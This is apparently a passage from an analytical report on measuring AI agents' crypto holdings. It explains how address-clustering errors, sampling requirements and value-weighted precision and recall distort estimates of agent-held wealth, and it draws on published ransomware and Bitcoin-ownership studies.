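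Scores should be separate for each framework. Suppose three frameworks each have ten agents, and every agent has 20 addresses and its own operator. Each framework then has 1,900 true pairs. Agents on framework A sweep their money into one address, agents on B receive money from exchanges and never combine it, and agents on C get money from the framework company's treasury.

| Framework | True pairs linked | False pairs linked | Precision | Recall |
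|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sweeps) | 1,900 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| B (exchange funding) | 190 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| C (shared treasury) | 1,900 | 18,000 | 9.5% | 100% |
| All three | 3,990 | 18,000 | 18.1% | 70% |

The combined scores don't describe any single framework. They would also have been different if the researcher had run more agents on A and fewer on C, so they can't be applied to the wider population unless the test has the same mix of frameworks, and nobody knows the population's mix.

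The researcher has to repeat the test when the software changes. If framework B begins sweeping money into one address, the clustering method's recall on its wallets could suddenly rise from 10% to nearly 100%, and a new default funding account could just as suddenly reduce precision sharply. Each result should state the versions of the framework and the clustering method, and the dates of the payments. Rerunning the old method on new payments would show whether it still works. BlockSci's CoinJoin filter, for example, did not work on newer CoinJoin designs.

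Like the registries, the test would leave out agents that avoid notice, so its results would apply only to agents whose operators agreed to take part.

### How many links to check

Suppose the analyst's clusters contain many links and the researcher checks *n* of them, chosen at random, without finding a mistake. The true error rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of all links is wrong, the chance of finding no wrong link among *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

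(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, if a check of 300 links finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 checks, and more if some of the links are wrong.

| Wrong links found | Upper limit on the error rate | Checks needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 30,000 |
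| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 77,500 |

The researcher should decide the number of checks in advance, because testing many batches and reporting only one without errors makes the method look better than it is.

The checks also have to be independent. If an analyst linked all 246 addresses in a cluster through one funder, the cluster's 30,135 pairs all depend on whether that funder is a person or a platform, so together they amount to one check. The same number of pairs would be enough to show an error rate below one in 10,000 if they were independent.

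This makes a convincing test of agent wallets expensive. It takes 19 links to join an agent's 20 addresses, so 30,000 links would require about 1,580 agents. At the earlier low estimate of $1 an hour, running them for a week would cost about $265,000 for each framework. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 would take about 158 agents and cost about $26,500. Both estimates assume that the links within one agent are independent. If an agent's links are all right or all wrong together, 158 agents provide only 158 independent checks, and a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about 1.9%.

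Timing methods need even more checks, because with 491,587 x402 payers on Base, their false match rate can be no higher than about two in a million. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 1.5 million checks of unrelated pairs with no false matches. About 1,720 wallets with different controllers would provide that many pairs, but each wallet would appear in over 1,700 of them, so one wallet with unusual activity could affect many results.

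A random check can also miss the most harmful mistakes. If ten links out of a million each wrongly merge two exchanges, a random sample of 30,000 links has about a 74% chance of containing none of them. A researcher should examine every link that joins two large clusters, in addition to the random sample. This requires a log of merges, which the basic union-find algorithm doesn't keep.

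## From clustering errors to estimates of agent-held wealth

Clustering errors affect three measures of agents' wealth differently. The total wealth of all agents shows how much computing power they could buy together. The wealth of the richest agent, or of the richest population of copies, shows how large a single actor could become. The number of agents that can cover their costs for a given period shows how many would keep running that long without new income.

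### One population of a hundred agents

Suppose 100 agents have $1,000 each, so the true total is $100,000. Each agent keeps $100 at each of ten addresses. One is its main address, and each of the other nine is linked to it on the ledger. At the earlier low estimate of $1 an hour, running an agent for thirty days costs $720, so all 100 agents could last that long.

Suppose also that the analyst knows all 1,000 addresses belong to agents, but not which ones belong together. If the clustering finds each link with a probability of 0.7, it finds 6.3 of an agent's nine links on average. Ten separate addresses make ten clusters, and each link reduces the number by one, so an agent appears as 10 − 6.3 = 3.7 agents on average. The 100 agents look like 370, with an average of about $270 each. Few clusters have a balance near that average, because an agent typically appears as one cluster with about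 $730 around its main address and two or three single addresses with $100 each.

The total is still $100,000, because the sum of 1,000 balances doesn't depend on how the analyst groups them. For the same reason, false merges among the agents don't change the total. The answers to the other two questions do change.

| What the clustering does | Total | Richest agent | Agents with at least $720 |
|---|---|---|---|
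| Groups every address correctly | $100,000 | $1,000 | 100 |
| Finds each link with a probability of 0.7 | $100,000 | $1,000 | about 46 |
| Finds every link, but merges the agents in pairs | $100,000 | $2,000 | 50 |
| Merges all the agents into one | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1 |

The count drops to about 46 because a cluster needs eight addresses to reach $720, and the clustering finds at least seven of the nine links for only 46% of agents. The estimate for the richest agent is still correct because the clustering finds all nine links for about four of the 100 agents.

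False merges can also raise the count. If each agent had only $400, none could pay for thirty days, but merging them in pairs would produce 50 apparent agents that could.

If all 100 agents are copies of one ancestor, the last row of the table is the correct answer for someone studying populations. The population's $100,000 would pay for about 138 instances for thirty days. An analyst who grouped addresses by agent and reported that the richest holder had $1,000 would miss the population's combined wealth.

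### Missing addresses and outsiders

The total changes when the estimate leaves out an agent's address or includes somebody else's. Analysts rarely start with every address, so suppose they know only the 100 main ones. Each cluster then contains a main address and an average of 6.3 others. The average cluster is worth $730, so the total is $73,000. The addresses that the clustering fails to link are now left out of the estimate, whereas before they were counted as separate small agents.

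The arrangement of the links matters as much as the share of them that the analyst finds. Suppose instead that the ten addresses form a chain, each linked only to the next, and the analyst starts at one end. One missed link then hides everything beyond it, and the expected number of addresses found is

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹ ≈ 3.24.

The total falls to about $32,400, although the chance of finding each link is still 0.7. A Bitcoin peel chain lowers the estimate further because all the remaining money is at the end of the chain. The chance of finding all nine links is about 4%, so an analyst who started from the oldest addresses would find, on average, about $4,000 of the $100,000.

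Including outsiders' addresses causes errors in the other direction. Suppose the analyst finds every address but also makes one false merge with a custodian that holds $1 million for its customers. One link in 901 is wrong, but the total rises from $100,000 to $1.1 million, eleven times the true figure. The number of agents that can pay for thirty days is still 100, so an analyst who looked only at that number wouldn't notice the error.

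### Why a few large balances outweigh the average error rate

Multiplying the error rate by the average dollar size of an error can give a misleading idea of how far off an estimate is likely to be. Suppose an analyst accepts 900 links, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. One wrong link in 100 leads to a custodian with $1 million, and the others lead to accounts with $100. The expected overestimate is about $9,000, or 9% of a true total of about $100,000. But in about 99% of cases the total would be too high by a few hundred dollars at most, and in the remaining 1% by at least $1 million.

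Unequal wealth has a similar effect on missed links. Suppose one agent has $50,500, with $50,000 of it at a single address, and the other 99 have $500 each, so the total is still $100,000. If the analyst doesn't already know the $50,000 address, there is a 30% chance that a single missed link will halve the estimate, however well the clustering does on the other agents.

Research on ransomware shows how large these errors can be. In *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023) tested how the choice of method changes estimates of what criminals have collected. For CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted victims' files and demanded bitcoin for the key, two seed addresses from earlier studies had received payments worth $12,532. The common-input heuristic expanded them to 968 addresses, which had received $528,046.

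Another study used the same two seeds plus two more, and the heuristic returned 12.8 million addresses and a total of $26.4 billion. One of the extra seeds was a customer's wallet at the exchange BTC-e. The other was in a faulty cluster that had grown around an address whose private key is an empty string, so anyone could sign for it. Gomez and colleagues suspect, but can't prove, that neither seed was connected to CryptoLocker.

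They then counted only direct payments to the two extra seeds and ignored the clusters around them, which reduced the total to $12.0 million. Keeping only payments that matched the known ransom amounts and dates reduced it to $313,330, close to the $309,935 that the two original seeds gave with the same filters. Those filters alone, with the huge clusters still included, left a total of $32.8 million. An analyst estimating agents' wealth couldn't use them, because a balance can be any size and there is no expected amount to match it against.

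Gomez and colleagues also examined 8,816 seeds from six kinds of crime and found that about 0.7% were wallets at exchanges and similar services. A database of labelled addresses had missed nine of these wallets. Before a second method identified them, the estimate for giveaway scams was $6.1 billion, 503 times the final figure of $12.2 million.

Removing suspected custodians can also make a total too low. When Gomez and colleagues added change addresses to the clustering, the two CryptoLocker seed addresses ended up in a collapsed cluster of 160 million addresses, some of which belonged to exchanges. The filter classified the whole cluster as an exchange and kept only the direct payments to the seeds, so the estimate fell from $528,046 back to $12,532.

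### Correcting a total

The pairwise precision and recall from the first section don't help with totals, because they count pairs of addresses regardless of how much money those addresses hold. Value-weighted precision is the share of the estimated total that belongs to agents, and value-weighted recall is the share of agents' money that the estimate includes.

Let *E* be the estimated total, *T* the true total and *C* the money in the estimate that really belongs to agents. Then

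precision *P* = *C*/*E* and recall *R* = *C*/*T*.

The first equation gives *C* = *E* × *P*, and the second gives *T* = *C*/*R*. Together they give the correction:

*T* = *E* × *P*/*R*.

In the example where the analyst knew only the main addresses, the estimate was $73,000, precision was 100% and recall was 73%. The formula gives $73,000 × 1/0.73 = $100,000. In the example with the custodian, the estimate was $1.1 million, of which one-eleventh belonged to agents, and recall was 100%, which again gives $100,000.

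Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out, so an estimated total can be nearly right even when the list of supposed agents is mostly wrong by value. Müller and colleagues found a whole-cluster precision of 0.36 and recall of 0.44, not weighted by value. If the value-weighted figures were the same, the correction factor would be 0.36/0.44, or about 0.82. An estimate of $100,000 would then imply a true total of about $82,000, making the estimate 22% too high. But only $36,000 of the estimate would be agents' money. The other $64,000 would belong to other people, and the estimate would leave out about $46,000 that agents did hold.

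To use the formula, the analyst has to measure *P* and *R*. Precision is easier to measure than recall because the analyst can check a sample of the estimate. The sample should give each dollar the same chance of selection, a method that auditors call monetary-unit sampling. In the custodian example, a random sample of 100 of the 1,001 addresses has a 10% chance of including the custodian. If the analyst samples dollars instead, each draw has a 91% chance of selecting the custodian.

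Analysts can't measure recall from the estimate itself, because it leaves out the money the method missed. They need a group of agents whose addresses they already know, like the test wallets described in the previous section. Those agents should distribute their money as real agents do. If each test agent has only $10, the test can't show how often the method finds a rich agent's main store of money.

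DeadBolt, a ransomware program that attacks storage devices, is a rare case in which researchers could measure recall by value. After a victim paid, the operators published the decryption key in a Bitcoin transaction sent from one of a few reused addresses. Gomez and colleagues first collected 4,997 payment addresses from two services that scan the internet, but only 34 had received a victim's payment, for a total of about $63,000. The common-input heuristic couldn't find any more because the operators had not yet spent the money. The researchers then followed the key transactions to the payments that the scans had missed, which raised the total to $2.47 million. The scans had therefore found about 2.6% of the money, and the researchers could not have determined from the original data how much was missing.

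Agents' payments have no comparable mark. Recall measured on volunteers' wallets does not apply to agents that have no link to any seed, so the corrected total covers only agents like the ones in the test. An analyst also cannot reuse the precision from another study, because precision depends on how common agents are among the addresses searched.

### How better clustering has moved published totals

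Möser and Narayanan tested how much their improved clustering, which adds change addresses, would alter economic estimates. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* reports that the estimated flow from 15 darknet markets to exchanges rose by 13.8%, from 823,839 to 937,330 bitcoins, because the improved clustering attributed more addresses to the markets and so counted more of their payments. The median increase per market was 11.5%.

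In the other test, an estimate of how many bitcoins change hands per day fell by 11.9%. This estimate is meant to exclude payments that people make to themselves, and the improved clustering recognised more of them. Incomplete clustering can therefore make an economic estimate too high as well as too low.

Möser and Narayanan say that studies that don't fully account for clustering are off by at least 11% to 14%. This assumes that the improved clusters are more accurate than the basic ones, which is likely, but wrong links could explain some of the increase in darknet flows. They also compared their method with the 2013 rule by Meiklejohn and colleagues. The two methods identified different change outputs in only 1.9 million of the 81.1 million payments that both covered, but the amounts they picked differed by 4.1 million bitcoins, or $38.7 billion, in total.

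Estimates of who owns bitcoin are closer to the question of agent-held wealth because they concern balances. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) found that 2,258 addresses held at least 1,000 bitcoins each at the end of 2020, for a total of 7.9 million, almost half of all bitcoins in circulation. If each address belonged to a different person, a few thousand people would have owned almost half the currency.

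However, exchanges keep most of their customers' coins in "cold wallets", a few addresses whose keys they store offline. Because these addresses rarely send payments, the common-input heuristic often fails to link them to the exchange's other addresses. Makarov and Schoar therefore traced each rich address's coins back through earlier clusters until they reached a known company, a large unidentified cluster, or an old cluster that they knew wasn't an exchange's cold wallet. They classified 1,154 of the addresses as linked to intermediaries such as exchanges, 1,013 as belonging to individuals and a few dozen as ambiguous.

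Makarov and Schoar estimated that individuals held 8.5 million bitcoins and that the richest 1,000 clusters held about 3 million of these, or 35%. They acknowledged that the true concentration is probably higher, because some of these clusters may have the same owner. For example, they counted about 20,000 addresses from Bitcoin's earliest days as 20,000 people, although Satoshi Nakamoto probably mined the coins in all of them.

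These early addresses hold more than a million bitcoins altogether, but only about 50 each, far too little for the top 1,000. If the analyst merged them, the individual total would still be 8.5 million, but the richest 1,000 would hold about 4 million, or 47%. False splits had the same effect in the table of 100 agents, where they changed how rich the richest seemed but not the total.

The paper also calls the number of clusters a lower bound on the number of separate holders. This seems backwards, because missed links make the number of apparent holders too high and the holdings of each too low.

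Grouping addresses doesn't always make ownership look more concentrated. Glassnode's *No, Bitcoin Ownership is not Highly Concentrated* grouped bitcoin addresses into entities, accounted for those belonging to exchanges and miners, and concluded that ownership was much less concentrated than often reported. Makarov and Schoar still describe individual holdings as highly concentrated. The two claims are compatible because Glassnode compared its result with other published figures, while Makarov and Schoar described how unequal the holdings are. Both results depend on whether an exchange counts as one rich holder or as a custodian for many smaller ones.

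### Payments and balances

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much money AI agents hold. The available figures are for payments, and they differ widely.

Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* gives an "adjusted volume" of about $15.0 million for x402 since its launch in May 2025. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites a Keyrock report that puts agents' payments at over $73 million between May 2025 and April 2026. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, found $2.59 billion of payments in August 2026 alone, or $317 million after removing one contract.

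| Source | Period | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | From May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Keyrock, cited by OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Jin and colleagues, Base only | Thirty days to August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | 5.5 cents |

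The contract that Bitquery removed belongs to a bridge, a service that moves USDC from one blockchain to another. On the network Arbitrum it received 97.5% of the month's volume, from 34,577 payers whose median payment was $749. Bitquery says the bridge's business has nothing to do with agents. The payments were counted because people made them with the same kind of signed authorisation that x402 uses. If nothing else in the total was wrong, the value-weighted precision before the removal was about 12%. Even the remaining $317 million is far above the other monthly figures, probably because Bitquery covers more networks and uses a broader definition.

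None of these totals measures how much money agents hold. Suppose two agents each spend $30 a month. One receives a dollar every morning and spends it by night, so its average balance is 50 cents. The other receives $360 in January to last the year, so its average balance is $180. Their payments add up to the same amount, but the second agent's average balance is 360 times the first's.

In general, if spending is steady,

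average balance = spending per day × average number of days a dollar waits before it is spent.

The $44.1 million that Ling and colleagues counted comes to about $158,000 a day. If payers held each dollar for a day before spending it, they would hold about $158,000 between them.

BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports a Chainalysis finding that the median time between topping up a wallet and its first payment fell from 73 days at the end of 2025 to 18 minutes. If every dollar waited 18 minutes before being spent, a flow of $158,000 a day would require balances of about $2,000. If every dollar waited 73 days, it would require about $11.5 million. These figures are only illustrative, because the time to the first payment isn't the average wait of a dollar, but they show how hard it is to estimate balances from the flow alone.

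Frequent refills also make it harder to decide whose money to count. According to the Turkish article *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, Chainalysis found that, among wallets that had made payments on at least two days, 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026 received more money within thirty days, up from 70.6% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025. If an operator tops up a wallet just before each payment, a survey of balances would show almost nothing in it, and most of the money available to the agent would be in the operator's account.

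Circular payments, like the fictitious x402 payments on Base, also inflate the flow without requiring much money. If two wallets with one owner pass the same $10 between them in 1,000 payments, they produce a flow of $10,000 from a balance of $10. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments were about $355,583. The facilitators paid these fees, so people could make many payments at almost no cost to themselves.

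Adding up deposits can also count the same money several times when an agent moves it between its own addresses. If one address receives $100 and forwards it to another, the deposits total $200. Gomez and colleagues removed such internal transfers from their crime data, and the total fell by 76%, from 171,995 to 41,092 bitcoins. This correction depends on clustering, because the analyst has to know that both addresses belong to the same group. Adding up balances at a single moment avoids this double counting, since the $100 can be at only one of the two addresses.

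The valuation date also affects the estimate. The ransomware group Locky received 15,397 bitcoins, worth $7.8 million when the victims paid. At the average price during DarkSide's 2021 ransomware campaign, the same coins would have been worth about $850 million. Payment-day prices are right for measuring victims' losses, but an estimate of holdings should use the price on the day of the survey. Agents that keep their money in USDC largely avoid this problem, but an agent that holds its own thinly traded token may be unable to sell it near the quoted price.

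Some payment data limit how much agents could have saved. Ling and colleagues matched Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services with the ledger and found 811 receiving addresses on Base. Of these, 624 had received a payment. Those 624 had a median lifetime income of $3.96, and only 249 had earned at least $10. At $1 an hour, $3.96 would pay for about four hours. An address can't have saved more from x402 sales than it received, but it may hold money from other sources, and many of these services may not be AI agents.

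A survey of balances would be fairly easy to start with the sample of 605 wallets that Jin and colleagues compiled, because anyone can look up what an address held at a given time. But some of the 605 are owners' addresses, so adding up the balances could count operators' savings as agents' money. If one of the owners is a platform that holds money for its users, its address could hold more than the other 604 combined.

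### A form for reporting an estimate

Readers can judge an estimate of agents' wealth only if they know the choices that produced it. Gomez and colleagues reviewed twelve studies of criminals' bitcoin income. Eight made their seed addresses available, but only two gave the exact block at which they stopped counting. Five of the studies estimated CryptoLocker's income, with results from about $310,000 to $1.1 million. They used different seeds, methods and dates, so it was hard to tell how much of the difference each choice caused.

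The table below shows a possible form, filled in for the 100 agents from the start of this section. The analyst knows their main addresses. Links that show control, such as a shared owner key, connect each of their other addresses with a probability of 0.4. Adding weaker links, such as a shared first funder, raises this probability to 0.7, but also attaches 40 operators' personal accounts holding $1,000 each and the custodian holding $1 million.

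| Item | Control links only | Weaker links added |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | One stated block on each network | The same |
| Seeds | 100 addresses, listed with their sources | The same |
| Total before checks by hand | $46,000 | $1,113,000 |
| Total after checks of all clusters above $5,000 | $46,000 | $113,000 |
| Richest agent after checks | About $800 | About $2,000 |
| Agents with at least $720 after checks | 2 or 3 | About 68 |
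| Value-weighted precision, from a test | Close to 100% | 55% to 75% |
| Value-weighted recall, from a test | 35% to 55% | 60% to 80% |
| Corrected total | $84,000 to $131,000 | $78,000 to $141,000 |

The form should state the unit (here, one deployment) and the networks and tokens covered. Snapshots of different networks should be as close together in time as possible. If an agent moves $500 from Ethereum to Base between two snapshots, the estimate may count the money twice or miss it.

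Counting only control links gives a lower bound on agent-held wealth, provided that the seed addresses are correct and the links do show control. On Ethereum and Base, these links would include owner keys that can spend alone and sweeps into an address that isn't a service. On Bitcoin, they would include joint spending after the analyst has removed CoinJoins. First funders, token approvals, likely change addresses and similar transaction timing are weaker evidence of control, so the lower bound would exclude them.

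The figure that includes weaker links is the upper end of what the analyst has linked, not an upper limit on what agents hold. In this example, it still misses 27% of the agents' money. The corrected range extends to $141,000, above the $113,000 the analyst found, because low recall means agents may hold much more at addresses nobody has linked.

Checking the largest clusters by hand takes relatively little work. Makarov and Schoar examined 2,258 of the roughly 900 million addresses on Bitcoin's ledger, and these held almost half of the money. An analyst of agents' wealth can sort the clusters by value and check them from the largest down until the unchecked ones hold too little to change the result. In the example, this catches the custodian but none of the 40 operators' accounts, because no cluster containing one holds more than $2,000. The measured precision has to account for those 40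 accounts.

The correction formula works only for totals. It can't correct the wealth of the richest agent or the estimated number of agents with at least $720, which ranges from 2 or 3 to about 68 when the true number is 100. An analyst could estimate how far off the count is by simulating a population with the measured error rates, but would have to assume how many addresses each agent uses and how it divides its money among them.
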